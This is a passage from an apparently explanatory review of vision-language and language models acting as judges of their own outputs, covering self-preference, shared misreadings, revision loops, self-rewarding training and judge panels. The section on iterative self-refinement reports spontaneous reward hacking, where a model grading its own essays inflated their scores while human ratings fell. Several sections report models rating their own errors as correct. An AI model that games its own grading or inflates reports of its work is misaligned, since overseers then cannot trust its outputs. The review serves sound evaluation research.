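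Correction can also raise the pass rate much more than it raises accuracy. With one error per caption, both rise by 40 points, the judge's pass rate from 60% to 100% and the true share of factual captions from 0% to 40%. But suppose every caption has four errors, and the model has a 40% chance of detecting each one independently. Nonfactual captions by GPT-4V and Bard in the chart study had about four faulty sentences each. Before correction, the model passes a caption only if it misses all four errors, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ = 13%. After correction, it passes every caption, but a caption is factual only if the model caught all four errors, which has a probability of 0.4⁴ = 2.6%. The pass rate therefore rises by 87 points, while accuracy rises by less than 3.

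In practice, models don't always misread an image the same way twice. GPT-4V was very poor at extracting data from charts, but it still rejected between a quarter and a half of its own corrections.

### How often models repeat a visual error

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, measured repetition in current models by asking them to click a named target on a screenshot. The researchers then asked the same model or a different one for a second click, and treated a clear disagreement between the two clicks as a warning.

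| Model that made the error | Errors caught by asking it again | Errors caught by asking another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% |

Between 64% and 83% of the wrong clicks therefore landed in nearly the same place the next time. Asking another model caught far more of these errors but also raised more warnings overall. Shi and colleagues also had models review and edit their own lists of the objects in an image, which is close to the caption-correction task. The models confirmed correct and incorrect entries at nearly the same rate.

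However, the illustration's assumption of an independent judge is too optimistic, because different models often fail on the same things. When GPT-6.1 missed an object in all three of its attempts, a single attempt by another model found it only 0.7% to 9% of the time on three image collections, and 18% to 26% of the time on document pages. GPT-6.1 found the most objects overall, so the objects it missed were probably hard for every model.

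*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar overlap on test questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, nearly every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and the overlap was greater between more accurate models. A Llama model that takes images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A judge with a different name may therefore share many of the generator's mistakes.

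*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions about scans and other medical images. Each model answered the questions, then judged in a fresh conversation whether its answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The researchers also had the models solve the questions again without showing them the original answer. In 79.0% of the cases where that answer was wrong, the new answer matched it or was compatible with it. The models couldn't defer to an answer they hadn't seen, so most of these errors must have come from how they handled the image and the question. The rate may be lower for everyday photographs. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

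### Judges that make little use of the image

A judge can also pass a false caption because it relies on the text and barely uses the picture. This differs from misreading, since the model may read the relevant detail correctly when asked about it directly.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, give the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims it is written on the bench. The judge chose the second answer, but when the researchers asked it the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined.

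To measure this failure, Zou and colleagues had judges choose between pairs of answers on which people had already stated a preference. The image reliance score is

IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

On the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, for a score of 1.0 point. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the score ranged from −1.0 to 4.0. These low scores show that the judges gained very little from having the image, but they don't prove that a judge ignores it, because the image could correct some verdicts and make about as many others wrong.

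The researchers then asked GPT-4o, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant and detailed. They defined informativeness bias as

IB = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% on pairs where the more informative answer was the right choice and 26.3%, worse than chance, on pairs where the less informative answer was right, for a bias of 59.0 points. The second kind made up only 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy still looked respectable. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would have been about 56%.

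Length explains only part of this bias. Longer answers are often more informative, but when the researchers made the two answers about equally long, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points, down from 59.0.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one text, and compare each answer with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, while that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model with much weaker vision, rose only from 56.2% to 59.5%. This fits the distinction between the two failures, because checking the image helps only if the model can read it correctly. If the model misreads the image, the merged text will contain the same mistake.

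Informativeness bias applies to any author's captions, so it isn't self-enhancement bias. But a model that writes detailed captions will benefit from this bias when it grades its own work, even if some of the details are false.

### What happens when the image is missing or wrong

*MM-JudgeBias* tests neglect of the image more directly. Lee and colleagues built 1,804 test cases from 29 existing benchmarks and had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10. They then altered the question or the image, for example by replacing the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture, and asked for a new score. The bias-deviation score is the average of

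BD = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

where y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. If a judge first gives an answer 9 points and then gives it 7 with a black image, BD is 2/8 = 0.25. A judge that always drops to the lowest score gets 1, and one that never lowers its score gets 0.

| Judge | BD with a black image | BD with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
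| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

In one case, the answer depended on figures in a financial report, and the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but still graded the answer on whether its arithmetic was consistent.

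Some judges may have given high scores only because they had to give a number, so the researchers reran the test and let three judges decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined only 9% of the cases with a black image, and its BD on the rest was 0.12, compared with 0.11 before. When the prompt instead required it to inspect the question, image and answer separately, its BD rose to 0.37, which suggests that part of the neglect of the image depends on the instructions.

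A good judge should also keep its score when a change doesn't affect the quality of the answer, such as flipping the picture or adjusting its colours. For these changes, the researchers used

BC = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A BC of 1 means the score stayed the same. The average BC for each of the four types of harmless change was between 0.84 and 0.91. A high BC doesn't by itself show that a judge scores accurately, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect BC.

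Lee and colleagues also found that three models tended to score their own answers higher than one another's, but this comparison had no separate measure of quality.

The medical study also suggests that the judges made limited use of the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and task type. The judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some of the replacements may have supported the original answer, but swapping the image should have reduced acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

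### Subtracting what the text alone suggests

If a judge gives a caption credit for sounding plausible, researchers can try to measure and remove that credit. In *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and asked it whether each description was accurate. Their self-judgment score was the logit for "Yes", the number the model assigned to that word as its next word. They then asked the same question without the photograph to get a "blind" score based on the text alone.

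The researchers compared the self-judgment score with FaithScore, an automatic measure of the share of facts in a description that match the image. Across LLaVA and two other models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.63 to 0.75, so the models' self-judgments contained useful information about accuracy.

Yang, Cui and colleagues also compared the self-judgment score with the blind score and found correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. InstructBLIP's self-judgment score correlated least with FaithScore and most with the blind score. They read the correlations with the blind score as evidence of a bias towards text. These correlations are fairly weak, though, and some of the overlap may be legitimate, because an implausible description is also more likely to be false.

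The debiased score is

S = (1 + α) × score with image − α × blind score

With α = 1, which the researchers used for captions, S is twice the score with the image, minus the blind score. Suppose a model is describing a table. "There is a knife beside the plate" scores 6 with the image and 5 without it, so S is 7. "There is a blue ribbon on the fork" scores 5 with the image and 2 without it, so S is 8. The ribbon sentence now ranks higher because the image contributed more to its score.

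The researchers used S to choose each sentence of a caption from five candidates. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't there was 24.4% with random choices, 19.0% with ordinary self-judgment, and 15.2% with the debiased score. Self-judgment therefore helped even without the correction. The further gain of 3.8 points is less certain, because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of 500 captions are treated as independent samples.

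Subtracting the blind score doesn't correct a misreading. If a model mistakes a cushion for a cat, the photograph itself raises the score of "a grey cat", and the formula counts that increase as visual evidence.

### Scoring how far an answer depends on the image

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, measured dependence on the image without asking the model for a verdict. Their method uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. It first finds the image patches that received the most attention while the model was writing, then hides a set percentage of them and calculates the entropy again:

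IS = H(masked image) − H(full image)

s = H(full image) − α × IS

Here H is the average entropy, IS is the image-information score and α sets its weight. A higher s means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose α is 1 and two answers both have an entropy of 0.5 with the full image. If hiding the key patches raises the first answer's entropy to 1.5, IS is 1.0 and s is −0.5. If it raises the second answer's entropy only to 0.6, IS is 0.1 and s is 0.4. The model was equally confident in both answers, but its confidence in the second hardly depended on the picture.

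Park and colleagues tested the method on questions that each came with an ordinary image and one that contradicted common knowledge. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the table shows AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Ordinary images | Images that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2% | 48.4% |
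| Image-information score alone | 60.9% | 75.2% |
| Both combined | 83.6% | 70.4% |

Entropy worked well when the image matched the model's priors and was useless otherwise. On the whole set, the combined score reached 77.0%, compared with 56.3% for confidence stated in words. The advantage was smaller for newer models. The combined score reached 64.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 65.2% on InternVL3.5-8B, slightly below the 67.4% of a rival method that samples several answers.

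VAUQ misses the same kind of error as the debiased score. Hiding the cushion would probably make the model less certain about its "cat", so the false caption would look well grounded. Both methods can detect that an answer depends too little on the image, but not that the model has misread it. They also need access to a model's internal numbers, which most commercial models don't fully provide.

### Separating misreading from favouritism

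An experiment could separate a shared misreading from favour towards one's own wording by varying the error and the wording independently. Researchers would start with images for which the judge had written a false caption, then show it four captions per image without naming the authors. For the dog photograph, where the judge wrote "cat" for the cushion, the predictions would be:

| Caption | If misreading is the only cause | If favour for its own wording is the only cause |
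|---|---|---|
| The judge's own caption, with "cat" | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Another model's wording, with "cat" | Passes as often | Passes less often |
| The judge's own wording, with "vase" | Passes less often | Passes as often |
| Another model's wording, with "vase" | Passes less often | Passes less often |

If the pass rates were, say, 70%, 65%, 35% and 30%, the shared error would account for 35 points and the wording for 5.

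The false captions would need to be equally hard to reject for other reasons. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of text, found that weaker models' solutions contain more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which make them easier to reject. A judge comparing its own captions with a weak model's could look biased for this reason alone. The general baseline of other models' wrong answers helps with this, but those answers don't necessarily contain the same mistake.

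Another test would give the judge the facts, such as the data table behind a chart. A preference caused only by misreading should then largely disappear. Existing results suggest that misreading isn't the whole explanation. Models favoured their own work even with references in the prompt, both when they graded one another's photograph captions and when they graded answers about images. Neither result is decisive, because the caption references leave out many details and one weak model accounted for much of the preference in the grading of answers.

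*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) comes close to the first experiment, but on text. A model checked its own wrong answers and three kinds of wrong answer from elsewhere, which were plausible, clearly wrong or unrelated to the question. It readily rejected the clearly wrong ones, so its tendency to approve answers depended on how hard the error was to detect. But the outside answers contained different errors from its own.

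Nobody appears to have run the full experiment with images. The medical study comes closest, since all six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. At these ratios, a judge that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

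A model could accept its own wrong answers more often than other models' because of favouritism, but misreading the image the same way when answering and grading would produce the same result. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while many of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can answer correctly. Since the models repeated 79% of their errors even without seeing the original answer, misreading seems the more likely main cause. A direct check would compare how often each judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts identical answers from other models.

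## When the grade guides revision or training

If a developer only reports a model's grade for its own caption, an inflated grade misleads the reader but doesn't change the caption. In many systems, the grade also determines whether the model revises the caption, which version it keeps, or which captions it learns from. An error that the judge misses then carries over into the next step.

In the simplest loop, a model keeps writing captions for a picture until it passes one of them itself. Let q be the share of its captions that are factual, t the probability that it passes a factual caption, and f the probability that it passes a false one. The share of accepted captions that are factual is then

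accuracy = q × t / (q × t + (1 − q) × f)

Suppose a model generates captions for an image until it passes one. Of the captions it generates, 40% are correct (q = 0.4), and it passes 90% of the correct ones (t = 0.9). If it passes 30% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.3), accuracy rises from 40% to 67%. If it passes 90% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.9), accuracy stays at 40%. If it passes incorrect captions more often than correct ones, say with t at 0.6 and f at 0.9, accuracy falls to 31%. The final pass rate is 100% in all three cases because the loop stops only when a caption passes.

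### Ten rounds of revising text

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a text-only revision loop. A model writes an answer, lists its errors and grades it, then uses the list to rewrite the answer and grades the new version. It keeps the new version only if the grade has improved, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words, and solved mathematics problems.

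The researchers defined bias as the average overestimate:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's score − true score)

An average can hide lopsided errors, so they added a second measure, distance skewness. If x is the model's score minus the true score for one output, then

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

where both sums cover all pairs of outputs, including each output with itself. With two outputs and differences of −2 and 2, dSkew is 0, because the errors are symmetric. With differences of 3 and 5, it is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875.

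Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25. An automatic metric that compares translations with a reference supplied the true scores for most of the study. One graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba examples from before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 | Own score, start | Own score, round 10 |
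|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

After ten rounds, all three models scored their own translations as nearly perfect, although the human scores had barely changed. In one example, GPT-4 translated a phrase about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4's score and the human score were both −11. Two rewordings later, the diabetes error remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen to 0.

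The researchers then replaced the model's list of errors with one from InstructScore, a separate model that could see the reference translation and reported the place, type and severity of each error but not how to fix it. All three models' translations now improved over five rounds, according to the automatic metric, and GPT-4 got the mice almost exactly right. So the models could revise, but they needed an accurate list of errors. Seeing the reference gives InstructScore a large advantage, though, and anyone translating a new text has no reference.

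Self-feedback did help GPT-3.5 include required words. It included all of them in only about 2% of its texts at first, and in about 20% by the fifth round. Checking whether a word is missing is much easier than checking whether a Yoruba sentence is about mice. Even on this task, the models' estimates of their progress rose faster than their actual progress.

### How much of the growth is favouritism

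Xu and colleagues also had models write several translations and pick the one they scored highest, as a developer might when choosing training examples. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32.

Some increase would occur even without favouritism. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and an unbiased judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.0 point too high on average with four candidates and 2.1 points with 32, because the judge picks the candidate it happened to overrate most. Keeping a revision only when its grade improves has the same effect. Grading the chosen version again in a separate request would remove this part of the bias, but not a real preference, because the random errors would not repeat.

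The models' failure to recognise bad work probably also contributes, as Lin found for single grades. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too harshly on average. After both models paraphrased those translations, their bias rose, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as improvements.

Seeing earlier rounds of revision can also inflate a judge's scores. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 act as both writer and judge while it revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human scores fell in the last round. But a second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay in isolation, gave scores close to the human ones. Since both judges were the same model, the inflation must have depended on the conversation. The gap between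 the judge's scores and the human ones was smaller with GPT-4, and it was no longer statistically significant for GPT-3.5 when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

This resembles the self-attribution effect in computer code and suggests grading each draft in a fresh conversation. But that is unlikely to be enough, because the models in Xu and colleagues' loop received only the latest version and feedback, and their bias still grew.

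### Asking a vision-language model to correct itself

Cui, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test with images in *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)* (October 2023). They collected images that GPT-4V tended to misread, such as a diagram of the solar system with Saturn removed. When GPT-4V answered wrongly, they told it so and asked it to find the problem and answer again. They report that this removed 16.9% of the errors.

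The figure may instead be a gain in percentage points, because the results by category imply that GPT-4V fixed between 17% and 34% of its errors. More importantly, GPT-4V did not have to detect these errors, because it was told in the prompt that its answer was wrong. The largest gain, from 12.1% to 42.4% accuracy, was on questions that suggested a false answer, where GPT-4V could often succeed by reversing its first answer.

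Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *VISCO*, separated finding errors from fixing them. They took 1,645 answers to questions about images and had people write a critique of every faulty step. Models then corrected the answers using either the human critiques or their own. The score is

correction gain = share of wrong answers fixed − share of correct answers spoiled

| Model | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
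|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

Human critiques may reveal part of the answer, but the difference is large enough to suggest that detecting errors was the main obstacle. The models tended to approve wrong steps and had more trouble checking the image content than the reasoning. Most of them were not judging their own answers, so this is a general weakness rather than favouritism. Making the judge list each claim that depended on the image and check it separately raised the correction gain by up to 11.5 points.

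A positive correction gain doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because the more accurate a model is, the more correct answers it can spoil and the fewer wrong ones it can fix. If a model is right 80% of the time before revision, then fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its correct ones, the gain is 20 points, but accuracy falls by 2 points (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10).

Later models trained to reason step by step had the same problem. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) inserted an error into the reasoning of two such models. On mathematics questions with images, the models showed signs of reconsidering in only about 10% of cases. Asking them to revise complete answers did not improve accuracy, even with critiques from another model. Outside feedback therefore doesn't help if it is poor or the model can't use it. Ding and Zhang then used 20,000 annotated examples to train a model to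 correct itself. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 64.1% before self-correction and 65.4% after.

*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that prompted models mostly keep their first answer, so they rarely turn wrong answers into correct ones or correct ones into wrong ones. *ESC* (2026) describes a similar "self-correction blind spot", in which models can correct errors that someone presents to them but struggle to correct their own.

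### Choosing among its own answers

A model can also write several answers and select the best, which avoids the need to repair anything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a study of text, gives the condition for this to help. There must be a positive generation-verification gap, meaning that the answer a model selects from n attempts is correct more often than a single attempt:

Acc_ver(n) > Acc_gen

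Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *Aha Moment Revisited*. The table shows accuracy on 754 geometry questions. A majority vote takes the most common answer and needs no grading.

| Model | Single answer | Own choice from 4 | Own choice from 8 | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 23.5% | 48.3% |
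| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 52.3% | 57.7% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 58.9% | 62.1% |

The gap was positive for R1-VL-7B and strongly negative for VLAA-Thinker-3B, which did worse when it had more answers to choose from. The researchers attribute such losses to the models' tendency to solve the question again instead of judging the answers. Some models also chose better without the image. With four answers, removing the image raised VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy from 27.5% to 31.6%.

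### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

In a training loop, the selected answers change the model itself. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, applied such a loop to LLaVA-1.5, using about 13,000 images with prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate sentences for an image, then several continuations of each, until it has complete responses.
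2. Every sentence receives a reward, which also guides which candidates the model continues.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest total rewards form a pair.
4. Training makes the first response in each pair more probable relative to the second. The updated model then starts the next round.

The reward has two parts. The first, R_T, is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence, the product of its token probabilities. This is closely related to perplexity, so a loop that used R_T alone would directly reward familiar wording. It would also favour short sentences. If every token has a probability of 0.9, R_T is 0.35 for 10 tokens and 0.12 for 20.

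Zhou and colleagues added the second part because a sentence can be probable as text and still contradict the picture. R_I is a similarity score from CLIP, a separate model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The combined reward is

R = λ × R_I + (1 − λ) × R_T

with λ set to 0.9. For the photograph of the dog, suppose the false sentence about a cat has an R_T of 0.40 and an R_I of 0.20, while the true one about a cushion has 0.10 and 0.30. (Both scores run from 0 to 1 in this invented example.) The false sentence gets 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22, and the true one gets 0.28. If λ were 0.1, the false sentence would win by 0.38 to 0.12.

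The researchers compared the method with plain self-rewarding, in which LLaVA chose the better of two of its own responses. The first two columns show the share of 500 captions that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better. The last two show scores on a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, where higher is better.

| Training | Absent objects, 7B | Absent objects, 13B | Open questions, 7B | Open questions, 13B |
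|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 48.3% | 63.4 | 70.7 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 24.0% | 37.0% | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 21.0% | 28.0% | 71.1 | 74.7 |

Plain self-rewarding halved the errors of the 7B model, so a model's own preferences can be a useful training signal without outside help. But it lowered the scores on open questions, while the calibrated version raised them. For absent objects, the extra gain from calibration is clear for the 13B model but only 3 points for the 7B model, about 1.1 times its standard error.

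Shorter captions can't explain the improvement. The 7B model's captions became about 6% shorter, but the 13B model's became 20% longer and still contained fewer invented objects.

Both parts of the reward seem necessary. The 7B model's average over all benchmarks was 66.6 before training, 68.5 with R_T alone, 67.5 with R_I alone and 72.4 with both. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 40.8% to 21.0%. Most of the benefit came in the first round, and the fourth and fifth rounds together lowered the share only from 21.0% to 18.3%.

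CLIP is not a fully independent check, because LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder comes from CLIP and the two may make the same errors on an image.

### When checking is easier than writing

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that LLaVA can supervise itself because it is better at checking objects than at describing scenes. In their example, the model described a clock on a wall that had none, but answered "No" when they asked whether there was a clock. They asked the same kind of question about every absent object mentioned in 500 captions and deleted the ones the model said were not there. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%.

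This test makes the case look stronger than it is, because the researchers asked only about objects they knew were absent. A model that always answered "No" would have scored a perfect 0%. The test measures f in the first formula, but not t.

The OSCAR training method combines the model's check of each sentence, a search over possible continuations, and a comparison with the dataset's list of objects in the image. After one round, the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image was 46.7% with the model's check alone, 44.0% with the search and the object list, and 32.0% with all three. The model's check was therefore useful mainly alongside outside information, although a similar baseline without the search reached 38.4% in the paper's main comparison. Some of OSCAR's improvement also came from mentioning less, as its captions covered 45.7% of the objects on another benchmark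 after three rounds, down from 49.6%.

Outside information also has to suit the model. When the researchers trained LLaVA on detailed descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, the share of LLaVA's responses with hallucinations rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. They think LLaVA learned to mention small details that it could not detect.

These results suggest that a loop improves accuracy when the judge rejects false outputs more often than true ones and revision fixes more answers than it spoils. This is most likely when the check is a narrow question, such as whether a word is missing or an object is present, or when the score includes accurate information that the model did not have while writing. If the judge repeats the misreading behind an error, or mainly rewards plausible wording, further rounds will raise the self-grade without making the output more accurate. This is a particular risk with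 charts, because the model has to read an unlabelled value from the chart in the same way to check it as to write it.

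## Replacing the judge or hiding the author

The chart study advised developers not to let a model evaluate its own captions. The simplest alternative is to use another model, but that helps only if the new judge doesn't share the generator's preferences and mistakes. Other remedies keep the same judge but disguise which model wrote the output, or change the question the judge is asked.

### A judge from another family

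*Preference Leakage* found that judges favoured models trained on text generated by the judge itself, by a model derived from it, or by another model in the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of these "students". For each student, the researchers calculated

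leakage = (W − A) / A

where W is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and A is the average of W and its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. Then A is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The final score averages the two students.

For Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The score only compares two judges with each other, so the near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. If both favoured the same style, they would agree about both students and the score would still be near zero.

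The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. When the teacher only chose the better of two answers that the student had written, the score fell to 5.2%. The bias therefore seems to depend mostly on the student copying the teacher's text.

Asking a judge whether it recognises a student's text doesn't reveal the problem. In pairs, GPT-4o identified its student's answers 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. The students' answers clearly carried traces of their teachers, because a small text classifier worked out which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

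A judge unrelated to the model it grades is hard to find because most companies don't disclose their training data. A specialised checker can also be related to a model it grades. ChartVE, for example, shared a base model with one of the correctors it scored.

The researchers also tested five remedies for bias when the judge and generator are related. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that people had already labelled, with one answer in each pair coming from a model trained on GPT output. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer, minus how often it wrongly chose the other one.

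| Remedy | Bias in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a held-out set of examples | 7.3 |

Only the last one helped much, and it needs a separate set of examples from which to estimate the bias.

### A panel of judges

If no single judge is neutral, a developer can combine several. Koyama and colleagues did this for image captions with a panel called Pomms. They chose its members and weights to match human ratings from Nebula, a collection of 32,978 captions that 805 people had rated. The selection procedure added one judge at a time, and a simple statistical model gave each judge a weight. The panel's score for a caption is then

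score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is a judge's score and w its weight. If a judge with a weight of 0.2 gives its own caption 10 undeserved points, the panel's score rises by only 2.

The researchers used 26,382 captions to fit the weights, 3,298 to choose the members and another 3,298 for the final test. They also tested the panel on Flickr8k-Expert, which they had not used in the fitting. The table shows agreement with people as 100 times Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties.

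| Judge or panel | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Adding Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| Adding Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

The researchers preferred the panel of five because its philautia score, their measure of self-preference, was closest to zero. It agreed with people 0.3 points more than GPT-4o did on Nebula, where the panel had the advantage of training on similar ratings, and 2.5 points less on Flickr8k-Expert. The panel of three looks like the better choice for most purposes. It agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both datasets, its philautia score was less than half of GPT-4o's, and it requires two fewer models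 than the panel of five.

The low philautia scores are also less impressive than they look, because a mixture of five of the twelve judges will usually be close to the average of all twelve, even if that average is wrong.

The panel removed most of its members' preferences for their own captions. When the panel judged the captions instead of the model that wrote them, the standardised score fell from 3.03 to 0.34 for InternVL2.5's captions, from 2.00 to 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2's, and from 1.83 to −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision's. The panel therefore marked LLaVA-OneVision's captions lower than most judges did.

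### How much bias a majority vote leaves

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family, that graded text by majority vote. In programming, GPT-5's bias ratio was 20.15, meaning that it wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The panel reduced the ratio for GPT-5's failures to 4.18, which still favored GPT-5. On simple writing instructions, none of the five changes was statistically significant.

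A majority vote leaves some bias because the generator's own vote can break a tie. Suppose four members of a five-member panel each independently pass a false caption 30% of the time, and the fifth always passes its own captions. The panel will pass 35% of the fifth member's false captions. If an unbiased judge with the same 30% error rate took the fifth seat, the panel would pass 16%.

It is therefore better to leave the generator and other models from its family off the panel. For medical advice, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the gold judgment, and one of the five was from GPT-5's family. Removing that model raised GPT-5's measured ratio from 1.54 to 1.67, so including it had hidden some of the bias.

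The researchers conclude that accurate members matter most for reducing a panel's bias. The regression they cite doesn't support this. It covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but it predicts the average bias of individual members rather than the bias of their combined vote. In the regression, members are also more biased in panels where they are more accurate.

Their data show why a panel cannot remove every error. They looked at requirements that every generator had failed, so the correct verdict was always "no". If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their agreement on these cases would have been no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for writing instructions and 0.15 for programming. The judges wrongly passed some of the same failures, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

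### Training judges towards a consensus

A panel with fixed weights treats every comparison alike, although a judge may be reliable on most pairs and biased on those that include its own answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjust each comparison separately, without any human labels. Their method, tested on text, modifies the Elo system that chess uses to rate players. After each comparison, an answer's rating R changes to

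R′ = R + K × (S − E)

Here S is the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), E is the result that the two current ratings predict, and K limits how far one comparison can move the rating.

Ordinary Elo uses the same K for every comparison. *UDA* learns a separate K for each one, using features of the two answers and signs of self-preference, so a verdict that looks biased counts for less. It also replaces the result S, normally 1 or 0, with an estimated probability of winning. For example, if two answers have equal ratings, E is 0.5, and a win with K = 32 adds 16 points. If the judge seems to be favouring itself, the method might lower K to 8 and S to 0.7, and the win would add only 1.6 points.

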